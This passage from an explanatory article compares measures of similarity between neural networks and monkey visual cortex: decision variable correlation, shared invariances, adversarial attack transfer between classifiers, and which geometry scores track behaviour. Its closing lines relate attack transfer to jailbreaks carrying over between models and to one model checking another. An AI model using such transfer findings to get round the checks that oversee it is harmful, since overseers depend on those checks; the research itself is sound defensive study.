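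The researchers correlate two systems' decision variables across images of the same category, then average the correlations over all categories and pairs of categories. Agreement that cars differ from planes therefore doesn't raise this score, although it would raise an RSA score. To correct for noise, they split each system's units in half, measure how well the halves agree, and divide the correlation between systems by that agreement.

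They applied this to 3,200 images and to recordings of 100 neurons from each of two macaques, in inferior temporal cortex and V4, an earlier visual area.

| Comparison | Average decision variable correlation |
|---|---|
| One monkey with the other | 0.57 |
| Monkeys with 43 networks trained on ImageNet | 0.29 |
| Monkeys with nine adversarially trained networks | 0.27 |
| Monkeys with 13 networks trained on larger datasets | 0.24 |
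| Adversarially trained networks with one another | 0.69 |

Ordinary networks were about as similar to one another as the two monkeys were. Among the 43 networks, those more accurate on ImageNet tended to be less similar to the monkeys (correlation −0.70). Every group of networks was much less similar to the monkeys than the monkeys were to each other, though this benchmark is uncertain because it comes from a single pair of animals.

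These results differ from those of Geirhos and colleagues, who found much more agreement between networks than between people and almost none between networks and people. The decision-variable researchers reanalysed the earlier data and found two likely reasons for the difference. People and networks differed in accuracy, which limits κ. The networks also shared a bias towards some categories, because Geirhos and colleagues had averaged the probabilities of related classes to convert ImageNet's 1,000 classes into the 16 categories that people chose from. A newly trained readout removed most of the discrepancy.

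Ignoring a shared bias is useful for comparing representations but less clearly useful for predicting failures, because two networks that both label almost every image a bird will misclassify the same photographs of cars.

The method also replaces each system's own readout with the best one the researchers can find. In the earlier example, two systems have the same representation, but one answers by x₁ and the other by x₂. Their decision variable correlation would be 1 even though they have different weaknesses. The method does help in a case where RSA understates similarity. Making one unit's response 100 times larger lowered the RSA score to 0.5, but the best weighted sum compensates for the change, so the decision variable correlation would stay at 1.

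### Searching for inputs that divide two systems

A set of photographs may not include any inputs to which two systems respond differently, so some researchers construct such inputs. A model metamer is an artificial input that produces nearly the same response in a model as a natural one. If the metamer of a dog doesn't look like a dog to people, the model is ignoring something that people use. Jenelle Feather and colleagues used metamers in 2023 to compare networks with human perception. People recognised metamers from adversarially robust networks more easily, according to the paper on decision variable correlation.

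*Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* applies the idea to pairs of networks. It uses inverted images, each made from random pixels so that network A responds to it almost as it does to a photograph. The researchers give network B both the photographs and the inverted images and calculate the CKA score between its two sets of responses. The score is close to 1 if B ignores the same differences as A. Swapping the networks can change the score. For example, a network that gives the same response to everything ignores whatever any other network ignores, but the other network may respond to differences that the first ignores.

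The table shows results for pairs of ResNet18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. Where a cell has two figures, they are for the two directions.

| Training | Ordinary CKA | Shared invariance | Shared invariance, worst case | Same class for constructed images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both normal, different random starts | 0.97 | 0.61, 0.56 | 0.09, 0.06 | 52%, 35% |
| Both adversarial, different random starts | 0.94 | 0.93, 0.94 | 0.10, 0.08 | 89%, 90% |
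| One adversarial, one normal | 0.54 | 0.41, 0.51 | 0.05, 0.07 | 14%, 56% |

Ordinary CKA rates the two normal networks as slightly more alike than the two adversarially trained ones. But the normal networks often disagree about images that one of them represents almost identically to the original photographs. The researchers explain that finding out what a network ignores requires changing its input, which a score based on recorded responses doesn't do. Adversarial training doesn't guarantee agreement either. Networks trained with three different adversarial methods had shared-invariance scores of only about 0.5, although they were about equally accurate and robust.

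For the worst case, the search also looks for images to which B responds as differently as possible. It minimises

‖A(x′) − A(x)‖ − ‖B(x′) − B(x)‖,

so that x′ looks like x to A but not to B. Golan and colleagues (2020) had called such inputs controversial stimuli and used them to set models of human cognition against each other. The pictures that robust classifiers labelled as both lions and race cars are another example. In the worst case, the score falls to 0.10 or below for every pair, including the adversarially trained twins. The search can evidently find inputs that divide almost any two networks.

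Such networks may still share many adversarial weaknesses. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, pixel attacks transferred almost completely between classifiers that differed only in their random seeds, like the two normal networks here. The search for invariances starts from random pixels and can change them without limit, while an adversarial attack has to stay close to a real photograph. An attack also exploits changes that a network responds to strongly, while the invariance test concerns changes that it ignores. Two networks could respond strongly to the same changes but ignore different ones.

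### Attack transfer as a similarity score

The most direct option is to define similarity as the success of transferred attacks. *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability* does this for 69 ImageNet classifiers with accuracies between 79% and 83%. For every pair, the researchers took images that both networks classify correctly, attacked each network and tested the resulting adversarial images on the other. The similarity score is the logarithm of the average success rate (in per cent) across the two directions. Averaging hides any asymmetry between the directions, but it allows the researchers to group the networks.

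They sorted the networks into ten clusters. The basic type of architecture, such as convolutional network or transformer, influenced the clusters most. The design of the first layer, which breaks up the image, mattered about as much as components such as the activation function. ConvNeXt-T, a convolutional network that borrows several components from transformers, landed in a cluster of mostly transformers.

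The researchers also trained one convolutional network and one transformer in several ways. Their average scores, converted back into success rates, are roughly as follows.

| What differs between the networks | ResNet-50 | ViT-S |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights | 69% | 67% |
| Settings such as the learning rate | 57% | 68% |
| Training regime, such as data augmentation or self-supervision | 26% | 31% |

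Across the 69 architectures, the equivalent figure is 15%. Those networks also differ in how they were trained, so the drop isn't due to architecture alone. Even so, a developer who wants two classifiers with different adversarial weaknesses would gain very little from retraining the same one with a new random seed.

Scores from other attack methods correlated strongly with these. The success rate for a given pair can change several-fold with the attack, but the ranking of pairs seems more stable, at least for ordinary networks.

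Pairs with less transfer also tended to make better ensembles, in which networks combine their answers, but the correlation between similarity and the reduction in error was only −0.32 across 2,346 pairs. For groups of five networks, choosing each from a different cluster cut the average error by 14.1%, compared with 14.0% for choosing at random and 12.6% for taking all five from one cluster. Avoiding near-duplicates helped, but seeking more diversity than that added little. Networks that share adversarial weaknesses tend to share ordinary mistakes too, but the link is too weak to use one as a measure of the other.

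### Which geometry scores track behaviour best?

Direct tests can also show which representational scores to trust most. In *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024) compared 19 image models on 20 datasets, including silhouettes, pictures with altered textures, and new tasks such as recognising flowers. For each dataset, they calculated how similar every pair of models was, using several representational scores and behavioural measures such as error consistency and whether models confuse the same classes. They then correlated the representational scores with the behavioural measures.

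| Representational score | Average correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|
| Procrustes distance | 0.70 |
| Linear CKA | 0.66 |
| RSA | 0.53 |
| Linear regression from one model to the other | 0.30 |
| Canonical correlation analysis | 0.22 |

Canonical correlation analysis finds matching directions in two representations, and its score is unchanged by any invertible linear map. The scores that preserve the overall geometry did best, and Bo and colleagues recommend them for comparing models with brains.

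This is some of the better evidence for the statistical version of the argument, but two choices probably make the correlations stronger than they would be in practice. The first is the inclusion of randomised, untrained versions of four networks. An untrained network has an unusual representation and performs badly, so any score that separates it from trained networks will correlate with behaviour. If four of the 19 models were untrained, 60 of the 171 pairs would combine a trained network with an untrained one. Procrustes distance was also far better than regression at separating the two groups. Yamins and Nayebi raised this objection, and repeating the analysis with only the trained networks would largely answer it.

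Bo and colleagues also chose to measure behaviour with a new linear readout trained on each model's responses, so differences between the models' own readouts could not weaken the correlation. They acknowledge that another kind of readout might change the results. None of the 20 datasets contained adversarial attacks.

### The cost of waiting for failures

Measuring shared failure directly takes many questions when the models are good, because they rarely fail. Suppose two models are each 99% accurate on 10,000 questions. Each makes 100 mistakes, and if their mistakes were independent, they would share about one. If they actually share ten, joint failures are ten times as common as chance predicts, but κ is only 0.09. Despite the low κ, that overlap would matter a lot to a company using one model to check the other. With only 1,000 questions, the expected number of joint failures would be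 one, too few to estimate the rate with any confidence.

Attacks produce failures on demand, but they take more computation than CKA. To compare one new classifier with the 69 others using 50-step attacks on 5,000 images, a developer would need about 250,000 passes through the new network and another 345,000 to test the attacked images on the others. CKA would need 5,000 passes if the developer had saved the other networks' responses.

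A geometry score avoids most of this and is available before anyone knows of any failures. But a CKA of 0.9 doesn't indicate whether to expect 10% transfer or 80%. The only way to find out is to run attacks on other pairs of models with similar scores and measure how often they transfer. Even the choice of what to measure can depend on such data, as when Angell and colleagues chose which layer to compare.

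Searching for disagreement between two models requires neither known failures nor correct answers, because it compares the second network's response to an altered image only with that network's response to the original. It does require the gradients of at least one model, and it shows that the models differ but not which one is wrong.

None of these methods can test whether a jailbreak that hasn't been invented yet will transfer between models. A geometry score calibrated on older jailbreaks will help only if the new one exploits the same shared properties of the models.
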